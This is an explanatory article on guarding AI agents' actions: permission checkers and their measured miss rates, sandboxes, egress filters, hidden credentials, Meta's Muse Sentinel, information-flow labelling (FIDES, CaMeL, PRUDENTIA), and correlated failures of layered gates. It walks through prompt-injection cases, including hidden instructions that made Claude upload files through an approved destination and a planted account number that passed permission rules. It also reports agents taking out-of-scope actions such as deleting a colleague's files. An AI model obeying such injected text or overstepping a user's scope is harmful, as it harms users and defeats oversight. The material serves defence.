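The study also included 244 cases with planted instructions, in which the false-block rates were about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. These cases can't show how many successful injections the checkers would miss, because all the out-of-scope actions came from ordinary requests.

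### Stronger models and more information

To test whether a better model would help, Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests again, once to each product's usual checker model and once to a stronger model from the same company. With the stronger model, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The lower miss rate therefore doesn't reflect better judgement. On the authorized actions from the planted-instruction cases, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

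The researchers also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under a common procedure, in ten settings. Miss rates, the share of out-of-scope actions approved, ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorized ones missed 29% of the former and blocked 30% of the latter. Showing the models tool outputs and details of each target, such as its owner, reduced false blocks from 25% to 16% but left the overall miss rate at about 59%. The effect on miss rates varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

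In OpenAI's own tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. Both findings could hold, because OpenAI's cases covered data leaks, weakened security and irreversible operations, where the danger is often visible in the action itself. A stronger model should recognise more of these, but it can't look up a limit nobody has written down.

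### Rules nobody had stated

For 132 of the study's 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs contained the rule that the action broke. In one task, the user asked the assistant to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The benchmark allowed the assistant to delete only the user's own. The assistant proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Telling the checker who owned the files wouldn't have settled whether to approve the deletion, because the request didn't limit the task to the user's own files.

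Whether the checker was at fault is debatable. A careful human assistant would probably have asked before deleting a colleague's files, and Anthropic instructs its checker to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized. But a checker that blocks whenever a request leaves something open will block much legitimate work, and Claude Code's checker already blocked 37% of authorized actions in this test. Asking the user would avoid both errors, but according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

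Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request. In the file deletion request, the added sentence allowed deleting only files in the test environment that belonged to the user and to one named part of the project. The checkers reviewed the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
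| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the original results because the researchers ran the checks again, and the checkers' decisions vary between runs. Across the study, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on different runs. The range for Codex comes from two runs with the added rules. Codex's drop in false blocks could be due to chance.

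The researchers derived the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so each one contained the rule that decided whether an action counted as out of scope. The results show that checkers can apply a complete and correct rule most of the time, but not that users would write such rules. Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or mistaken rules.

Some of the remaining misses occurred because tool outputs were withheld from the checker to keep hostile text away from it. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier output. In the common procedure, models given the full rule missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. The misses caused by withholding outputs become visible once the rules are clear.

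Codex's checker failed in a different way, by approving some actions it had rated as poorly authorized. It rates how well the user authorized an action and how much harm the action could do, then weighs the two. In the second run with the added rules, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually commenting that the effects were small or reversible. For the dinner, a checker like this might approve a 60-dollar deposit when the user had said 40, because 20 extra dollars is a minor loss.

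The added rules had their largest effect on the agents. When all three assistants repeated the 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Without the rules, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often failed for unrelated reasons.

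### AmPermBench and the 83% figure

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks built to test Claude Code's auto mode. The tasks are 32 versions of each of four jobs. The versions differ in how directly the user asks, from "cancel the stale job" to a remark that the job "could use attention", in how many targets the wording could match, and in whether a mistake would affect a test system or a shared, live one. Permitted and forbidden targets appear side by side and may differ only in their owner or ticket number.

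In April 2026, with an older Claude model, 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, including some that the checker never saw. The checker doesn't review edits to files in the project folder. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, and 51 of the 93 were out of scope. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes opened the file that listed the jobs and deleted the job's entry. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, because the agent was just using the tool it had.

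Of the 160 actions that the checker did review, it allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorized ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorized ones (31.9%). A language model labelled the actions using a fixed list of permitted targets, and a human agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. With the same model, the share of tasks completed safely was 29.7% without permission checks and only 32.8% in auto mode.

The checker was also more likely to miss an action when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it used a broad description (77.6%). Part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, but it is also consistent with a checker that reacts to how broad a command looks and doesn't verify each target. On live systems, the checker blocked more actions overall, so misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7% and false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

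In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager behaviour, where an agent trying to help goes further than the user would approve. This matches the 17% miss rate in the company's March report, based on 52 actions from its employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Even the top of that range is far below the AmPermBench results.

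| Tested by | Actions under review | Checker | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the checker | Claude Code | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | Codex | 9.7% |
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous commands | Claude Code | 11% |
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code | 17% |
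| Yang and colleagues | AmPermBench tasks | Claude Code | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues | AmPermBench tasks, reviewed actions only | Claude Code | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | AmPermBench tasks | Codex | 93% |

How the cases were selected probably explains most of this spread. An action entered Anthropic's set of 52 only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes mistakes that nobody noticed. Uploading a secret key or force-deleting shared work looks bad whoever requested it, but the forbidden action in AmPermBench is usually one that looks routine, such as deleting the wrong one of two similar files. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with the 17%.

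One weakness showed up in both kinds of test. When Anthropic examined its checker's misses, it found that the checker had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

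### What a block means when most actions are fine

Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are out of scope. The 2% is an assumption, but bad actions are surely rarer in real use than in a benchmark designed to provoke them. The example below uses Qwen Code's rates before and after Yang and colleagues added the rules.

| | 80% misses, 29% false blocks | 20% misses, 2% false blocks |
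| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 4 | 16 |
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 16 | 4 |
| Authorized actions blocked | About 284 | About 20 |
| All blocks | About 288 | About 36 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1.4% | 45% |

In the first case, 4 of about 288 blocks are right. A blocked action is even slightly less likely to be out of scope than the average action, 2% of which are. In the second case, 16 of about 36 blocks are right. Most of that improvement comes from the lower false-block rate, because there are 49 authorized actions for every bad one. If *r* is the share of actions that are out of scope, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

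share of blocks that are right = *r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*].

Even a good checker mostly raises false alarms when bad actions are rare enough. At Anthropic's rates, a checker misses 17% of out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others. About 81% of its blocks would be right if 20 actions in 1,000 were out of scope, but only about 17% if just one was. The software hands repeated blocks to the user, who may learn from a long run of false alarms to approve whatever the checker stopped.

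### From programming tools to personal assistants

Auto mode is spreading to Claude apps beyond programming, but Anthropic notes that its published safety data are only for Claude Code. Some assistants have no separate checker at all. *SudoBench* (2026) examined four open-source systems related to OpenClaw that connect models to chat channels and tools, and found that the model makes every authorization decision alone. The 19.2% overreach rate that Zhang and colleagues measured across areas such as travel and finance is for agents, not checkers.

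The percentages from programming tools therefore shouldn't be applied to a dinner assistant, but their causes are likely to apply there too. Personal requests leave out at least as much as technical ones. "Tell my friends I'll be late" doesn't specify which friends or how much of the reason to give, and the checker has no list of permitted recipients to compare the message against. A message to the wrong person also looks as ordinary as the single wrong deletions that Claude Code's checker tended to miss.

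Connectors to outside tools can make a checker's job harder. By default, Qwen Code shows its checker only the name of an outside tool, so that private content doesn't leak to another model, and the checker then blocks most such calls. Nearly everything a dinner assistant does goes through outside tools. A checker that sees only `pay`, without the recipient or the amount, has to block every deposit or allow them all. A user who gets tired of the blocks can add a rule that allows the tool, but its calls then bypass the checker.

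Mistakes are also harder to reverse. Claude Code lets edits in the project folder run without review partly because programmers can inspect and undo them later, but a message can't be taken back once a friend has read it. False blocks may also do more harm. A programming agent can often find another way to finish its task, but an assistant blocked from paying the deposit might try a different card, which the user may not want. If the assistant gives up instead, the user may lose the table.

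Personal assistants do have the advantage of taking far fewer consequential actions. For the dinner, the assistant could write out the scope before it starts ("message only Ana, and pay Trattoria Lucia once, up to 40 dollars") and ask the user to correct it. The checker would then have a rule to apply, and the user could still confirm the payment personally. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its own product keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

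## Limits enforced outside the model

A spending cap on the user's card applies even when the permission checker and the user have both approved a payment. Limits like this reduce the damage an assistant can do, and each prevents a different kind of damage, but they don't make the assistant less likely to go wrong.

| Limit | What a hijacked assistant can no longer do | What it can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
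| Isolation | Reach other files on the computer, or other users' data | Damage whatever shares its space, and misuse connected accounts |
| Outbound traffic control | Contact sites that aren't on the list | Use everything the listed sites offer |
| Hidden credentials | Copy a password for use elsewhere | Act in the account that the password opens |
| Short-lived token | Give a thief lasting access | Act until the token expires |
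| Single-use card number | Expose the user's real card | Pay the wrong recipient once |

The limits work only if the assistant can't change them. Microsoft warns that a control inside an environment the agent can influence is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

### Containers and virtual machines

Isolation means running the assistant's code in an environment separated from everything else. A container has its own files and processes but usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. It takes longer to start than a container, but code inside it has to break through the virtualisation software to get out.

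Anthropic uses a different design for each of its three main products. In the claude.ai chat app, Claude runs code in a hardened container on Anthropic's servers. This poses very little risk to the user, but Claude cannot access the user's files or keep its own workspace files after the session ends.

Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer and originally asked for approval before every command, file change and network connection. After finding that users approved about 93% of these prompts, Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude can read files but write only inside the project folder, with no network access by default. Most commands then run without asking the user, which reduced prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. A program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive injected instruction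 or a careless approval can get that program to run a command unprotected.

Claude Cowork does office work for people who mostly aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge a line of code that finds and deletes every temporary file on a disk. Anthropic concludes that when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, the boundary should allow none. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user has chosen, and the user can make that folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. In the first version, the whole assistant ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the model's loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which it says reduced security only slightly.

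Someone arranging dinner is much more like a Cowork user than a Claude Code user, so the argument for fixed boundaries applies to them too. But a virtual machine protects files, and arranging dinner puts few files at risk. Anthropic says that a compromised Claude can reach only the chosen folder "until the user adds connectors". The dinner assistant does nearly all its work through connectors, and a virtual machine won't stop it from emailing the wrong person.

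Isolation also makes an assistant harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators fetch activity logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Data that left through an approved destination

An assistant that can't connect to a stranger's server can't send a bank statement there, whatever it has read. Filters on outgoing traffic usually block connections by default. NVIDIA's sandbox for agents blocks all outgoing traffic until a developer lists the destinations the agent needs, and the company suggests starting with a short list and using the log of refused requests to find what is missing. Microsoft sells a similar filter. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes an audit mode for observing the agent's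 connections and an enforced mode that blocks forbidden ones.

Someone should read such a log before turning it into a list. The log for Microsoft's own Azure SRE Agent would have included a free text-recognition service to which the agent uploaded a screenshot against its instructions.

Traffic filters work even when nothing about the request looks suspicious. After the exercise in which a user's own prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials, Anthropic concluded that only a limit in the environment would have prevented the leak, either by blocking the outgoing request or by blocking access to the credentials file.

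But a filter that checks only the destination can let stolen data through. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how this could happen in Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them by uploading other files from the folder to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork can't function without contacting that service, so it was on the list of approved destinations and the filter allowed the upload.

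Anthropic used to think of the list as a set of addresses that were safe to connect to. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function that anyone can reach at that address. By the same reasoning, a user who allows the email provider's address so that the assistant can read mail also allows it to send mail, unless a narrower token or a permission rule prevents this. Allowing the payment service's address lets the assistant pay anyone who has an account there.

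Anthropic fixed the problem by changing the filter so that requests to its service pass only if they carry the token issued to the virtual machine they come from. An upload using an attacker's credentials now fails. The company noted that the established isolation software had worked and that the part it had built itself had failed.

A short list of allowed destinations also suits some assistants better than others. A program that files expenses may need only three addresses, but an assistant that searches for restaurants has to open pages nobody listed in advance. Because even a page request can carry private data in the web address, the restaurant assistant needs a gate that checks more than the destination.

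### Credentials the model never sees

A request to the email service has to carry a password or an access token, but the model doesn't have to read it. Deno Sandbox, a product for running untrusted or AI-generated programs, never gives the real secrets to the code it runs, according to Deno's *Security*. Software outside the sandbox inserts them when the code sends a request to an approved host, so an injected instruction to print the password would not reveal it.

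Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine gets a token that has fewer rights, covers one session and can be withdrawn without affecting the user's own login. Someone who steals the token gets less access for less time than they would with a password.

Hiding a credential from an assistant stops an attacker from taking it and using it elsewhere, but doesn't prevent its misuse. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction is still a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

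A single-use card number applies the same idea to payments. When Muse buys something, Link, a payment service built by Stripe, creates a number for that purchase, so neither Muse nor the shop sees the real card. A leaked number can't be used once the purchase has gone through. A second charge to the same number should also fail, which partly closes the gap in the earlier permission rule that let the 40-dollar deposit go out twice. However, an assistant that treats a paid deposit as unpaid can still start a new purchase and get a new number. The number also doesn't show whether the recipient is really Trattoria Lucia.

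### Muse and its Sentinel

Meta's Muse combines all of these limits in one consumer product. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) writes that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may already be under attack. The post describes the design at launch on 8 September but does not report how often it fails.

Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud. A container on that machine, called the runtime cell, holds the harness, the user's working files and the tools that Muse runs. Administrator rights inside the cell don't give administrator rights outside it, and the cell can't make certain requests to the kernel. Meta expects the cell to process hostile text, so it keeps the services that protect the user outside the cell, elsewhere on the machine. These include the credential store and models that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs,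 partly to detect prompt injection.

Muse uses the stored credentials without seeing them. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that Muse works with surrogate tokens in place of the real passwords. According to Meta, even a password that the user types into Muse's browser goes straight into secure storage.

Sentinel, a separate process that Muse can't override, controls everything Muse sends out. Muse can only propose an action, such as sending Ana an invitation. Sentinel then allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The user's permissions can distinguish reading from writing and can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Sentinel looks for a policy that authorizes the action and, if it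 finds none, notifies the user to ask for approval.

That notification bypasses the model proposing the action, so it is an enforced gate rather than just an instruction to ask first. Sentinel also allows finer control than a list of approved addresses, because a policy can permit one invitation to one person without allowing access to the whole email service.

Sentinel still has two weaknesses. Meta calls it an "agent", and if a language model does any of the matching between actions and policies, that part can go wrong in the same ways as the checkers in the previous section. Sentinel also depends on the user when no policy fits. Meta's executives told Axios they knew that people approve requests reflexively when there are too many. Muse therefore lets previously authorized, lower-risk tasks proceed, they said, but someone still has to decide which tasks are lower-risk.

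The virtual machine isolates users from each other but not from Meta. SiliconANGLE reports that a Meta engineer acknowledged to Wired that the company could technically look inside, although its policies forbid this. Meta has announced a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that before the product's release, Meta's engineers found several flaws that could have let code break out of a Muse virtual machine. According to an unnamed source at Meta and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive company databases. Meta executives wrote in an internal post that repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch. The source described some of the fixes as "half-baked protections". Meta told Koebler it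 was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Muse runs on. Anthropic's experience would suggest trusting widely used components like this one, and years of use do make them more dependable than a new filter, but they can still have flaws. Meta responded in part by restricting which network addresses the machines hosting Muse can reach, which limits what any escaped code can connect to.

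### Labelling the dinner

A traffic filter checks only where data is going. Information-flow control tracks where the data came from, who may see it, and whether a stranger's text prompted the request. It attaches labels to each piece of data, carries them along as the assistant combines data, and checks them before a tool call runs.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system of this type from Microsoft. Each value has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The other lists who may read it. For the dinner, the labels could look like this:

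| Data | Could an attacker have written it? | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | No: trusted | Anyone, by FIDES's default |
| Calendar entries the user made | No: trusted | The user |
| The bank's record of an earlier deposit | No: trusted | The user |
| Ana's reply | Yes: untrusted | The user and Ana |
| The restaurant's web page | Yes: untrusted | Anyone |

Ana is a friend, but someone could have taken over her account, so a cautious designer labels her messages as untrusted.

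When the assistant combines two values, the result is labeled untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. A note that draws on both the calendar and Ana's reply is therefore untrusted, and only the user may read it.

Two policies then decide most cases. Under the trusted-action policy, a call may run only if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, came from trusted data. Under the permitted-flow policy, a call may send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the trusted-action policy to consequential calls such as payments, lets a call that sends data run if it satisfies either policy, and always lets calls without consequences run.

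An ordinary assistant adds the restaurant's page to the text the model reads. From then on, everything the model decides counts as untrusted, because the hidden line may have influenced it. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees a name such as `#page_0` and can pass it to a tool, but doesn't see the contents. The difference matters for nearly every call:

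| Tool call | If the model has read the page | If the page stays in a variable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the calendar again | Runs | Runs |
| Tell Ana that the user is free after six | Needs approval | Runs |
| Pay the account number on the page | Needs approval | Needs approval, because the number is untrusted |
| Pay the account in the bank's record | Needs approval | Runs |
| Email a bank statement to a stranger, as the hidden line asks | Needs approval | Doesn't arise, because the model never reads the line |

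The third row is the case where Progent's permission rules failed. Here the number keeps its label wherever it goes, so the software can hold the payment without recognising the attack.

The assistant still needs some information from the page, such as whether a table is free. FIDES can give the page to a second model that has no tools and restrict that model's answer to yes or no. False information on the page can produce the wrong answer, but one bit is too little to contain a new instruction or an account number. A developer may therefore let the planning model act on the answer even though it comes from an untrusted source. If the answer is free text, FIDES keeps it in a variable, hidden from the planning model.

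### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the planning model away from untrusted text altogether. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains the steps. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. A second model, without any power to act, extracts values from untrusted text. In simplified form, part of the dinner program might be:

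```
page    = open_page("Trattoria Lucia, deposits")
account = extract("account number for deposits", page)
pay(account, 40)
```

The hidden line can change the value of `account`, but it can't add a fourth line of code that emails a bank statement, because the program was complete before anyone opened the page. The changed account number is still dangerous, so CaMeL also records the source and permitted readers of each value, and a policy checks these before `pay` runs.

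Fixing the plan in advance makes it rigid. The program has to process results the model hasn't seen, so the model needs to know their format beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that two benchmarks didn't document their tools' output formats. An ordinary agent can work out the formats when it sees the output, but the researchers had to add them before CaMeL could do reasonably well. They consider this a small, one-time job. It may be more work for an assistant like Muse, which can write its own connectors.

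Documentation doesn't help when the plan should change. If Ana replies that she'd prefer Saturday at a place her sister recommended, a person would adjust, but CaMeL's program can only follow branches the model wrote at the start. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to fixed plans in general and propose letting the agent replan freely while software checks each call. A language model supplies some of the facts for that check, including where an argument came from, so part of the system's flexibility comes from accepting labels that may be wrong.

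FIDES lets the planning model open a variable and read its contents, but treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and requires approval for most consequential calls.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never against FIDES with the checks on. They also never succeeded against the ordinary agent once it had labels and checks, so the checks provide the security, and the variables mainly help the agent get work done despite the checks.

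The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES excludes three that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded as successes, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Across the systems, the discounted cases included messages that the policies allowed and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. The researchers had also labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Someone labelling a real inbox doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through.

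The price appears in the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of FIDES's failures came from the model mixing up variable names or opening variables it didn't need. Stronger models reduce these failures. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and today's models would probably do better still.

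Other failures are by design. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and in 44% of them the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent has to read first. The policy blocks a payment made on the instructions of an untrusted file, whether the file is an attack or an honest bill. A better model won't change that, because the policy relies only on labels, which are the same for both files. The dinner deposit has the same problem if the restaurant is new to the user.

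Hiding data can also lead the agent to decide on too little information. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden because they were untrusted, so the agent picked out a transaction by its large amount alone and changed the password, which AgentDojo scored as a success.

### PRUDENTIA and the number of questions

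Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one above are unfair to labels, because these comparisons count a task as failed if FIDES would have had to ask the user even once, while the unprotected agent can do everything without asking. Real products ask for approval before consequential actions. A fairer measure is how many tasks an agent can finish with at most *k* approvals. By this measure, labels save the user work, because software can approve any call whose labels pass its checks.

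Their own system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can look for a route that won't need approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the agents finished the following shares of AgentDojo's tasks without asking the user anything:

| Agent | Tasks finished without any approval |
| --- | --- |
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 35.5% |
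| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

When the agents could ask for approval, the one that always asked needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, FIDES needed about 19, and PRUDENTIA needed slightly fewer. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 37 and PRUDENTIA needed 19, although PRUDENTIA also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

PRUDENTIA blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, without asking the user anything. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent from its task in between 15% and 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The user's only tasks in WASP were to post a comment or upvote a post. These are close to an ideal case for hiding untrusted text, because neither requires the agent to act on what a stranger has written.

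PRUDENTIA also reduces the number of questions by letting the user vouch for data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the assistant can ask once whether to trust the email instead of asking about ten separate actions. If the user agrees, the software relabels the email as trusted. This permits much more than approving a single action, so a mistake can do more harm. If a user sees only opening hours and deposit terms on the restaurant's page and vouches for it, the hidden instruction to email the bank statement would also count as trusted.

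Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that the user would catch every harmful request, an assumption that the experiments on confirmation requests make hard to believe. They do stress that confirmation requests need careful design, and suggest showing people the labels and the origin of the data, but they leave the design to later work.

### A permitted message with the wrong content

Neither Microsoft system's guarantees cover mistakes made without an attacker. The virtual machine's don't either, and it can't correct a model that has misread the request. For example, the earlier message that mentions the oncology appointment would still go out to a friend, Ana. The email service is an approved destination, the user asked the assistant to write to Ana, and the token is valid. The labels also mark the assistant's decision as trusted, because it has read only the user's request and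 calendar.

A designer could require messages to satisfy both policies. The software would then stop this message, because Ana isn't among the permitted readers of the calendar. It would also stop "I'm free after six", which has the same label because it comes from the same calendar. Labelling each field separately helps, for example by letting friends read the times but not the titles of appointments. But somebody has to make that choice for every field and every group of people, and the right answer changes. The user may well want Ana to know about the appointment if she is driving them home. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users mark private data as public in advance because whether to release it depends so much on the situation.

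Labels also don't cover what an observer can infer from the assistant's behaviour, because they track only the data itself. If the assistant reads a letter from the clinic and then cancels Friday's restaurant booking, the restaurant learns that something came up, even though none of the letter's text has left the inbox. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any outside action after the assistant has read something private.

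## How the failure of one gate weakens the others

The dinner assistant can have a permission rule, a permission checker and a confirmation request for the same payment. A bad payment then goes out only if all three miss it. The gates give much less protection if they tend to miss the same things.

### Multiplying miss rates

Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ stand for the first, second and third gate missing a harmful action. The probability that the action gets through is

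P(all three miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the second gate's miss rate on harmful actions that the first gate missed. That rate may be very different from the second gate's overall miss rate.

If the gates are independent, a miss at one gate doesn't make a miss at a later gate more likely, and the formula reduces to the product of the three ordinary miss rates. Three gates that each miss 10% of harmful actions then let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this product as the claim behind layered defences, and criticizes how everyone recommends layers without calculating how much protection a layer adds.

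Now suppose that 5% of harmful actions are invisible to all three gates, while each gate still misses 10% overall. Anyone who tested the gates one at a time would get the same results as before. Let *q* be each gate's miss rate on the other 95%, where the gates are still independent. Then

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.0526

P(all three miss) = 0.05 + 0.95*q*³ ≈ 0.0501.

About 5.0% of harmful actions now pass, fifty times as many as before. The first gate misses 10% of them, the second misses 53% of those, and the third misses 95% of what is left, so the third gate adds little protection. Ten gates with the same blind spot would still let through 5%. Shrinking the blind spot to 1%, with each gate still missing 10% overall, would cut the share that passes to about 1.1%.

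### The same gates over a month

An assistant that runs all day might take 6,000 actions a month. If 1 in 100 is harmful, that is about 60 harmful actions a month. More generally, if a share *h* of its actions are harmful and a share *P* of those get past the gates, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *hP*)ⁿ.

| Gates, each missing 10% | Harmful actions that pass | Expected number in a month | Chance of at least one |
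| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Three, with the shared blind spot | 5.0% | 3 | 95% |

The numbers in both calculations are illustrative, and 1 harmful action in 100 is probably too high for most users. The formula also assumes that the result for each action is independent of the others. If one planted instruction caused all 60 harmful actions and the gates produced the same result every time, the chance of the blind spot letting any through would be only about 5%, but if it let one through, it would let through all 60.

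### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes several safeguards fail together. For example, two backup pumps that share a power supply both stop when it fails. A standard measure is the beta factor, the probability that whatever made one component fail also makes the others fail. In the earlier gate example it is 0.5, because half of each gate's misses come from the shared blind spot.

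Components built separately can still fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with programs that different people wrote to the same specification. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. A later team repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial common failure. Separately built components may also fail together simply because some cases are hard for everyone.

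In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between gates on agent actions, using 560 actions that a gate should block, a set of 174 fixed rules, and four language models as checkers.

| Pair of gates | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
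| Two models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the gates' individual miss rates. For the invented example, ln 0.0501 / ln 0.1 ≈ 1.3, so the three gates with the blind spot are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. If referring an action to a human doesn't count as stopping it, pairs of models were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and rules with one model to 1.86 to 2.09. All four models together were equivalent to only 1.65. Choosing models from different companies helped little.

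Improving one gate didn't always improve the stack as a whole. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but caught nothing that any combination of three models had missed.

The result for rules is less certain than the one for models. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after testing on another. On the third, the rules missed 52.9%. On a collection from another team, pairs of rules and models fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang concludes that the tests detected no correlation between rules and models but did not prove independence. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the gates. Someone familiar with the fixed rules could phrase a harmful command so that it triggers none of them.

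### Gates that read the same false information

A fixed rule and a language model check an action in different ways, so one can catch what the other misses. But this doesn't help if both receive the same false fact. The planted account number that got past Progent's rules in the earlier example can also mislead the checker and the user, because the payment call and the confirmation request both repeat it.

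Missing information has the same effect. If none of the gates has access to the restaurant's cancellation policy, none can flag a booking with a 200-dollar cancellation fee.

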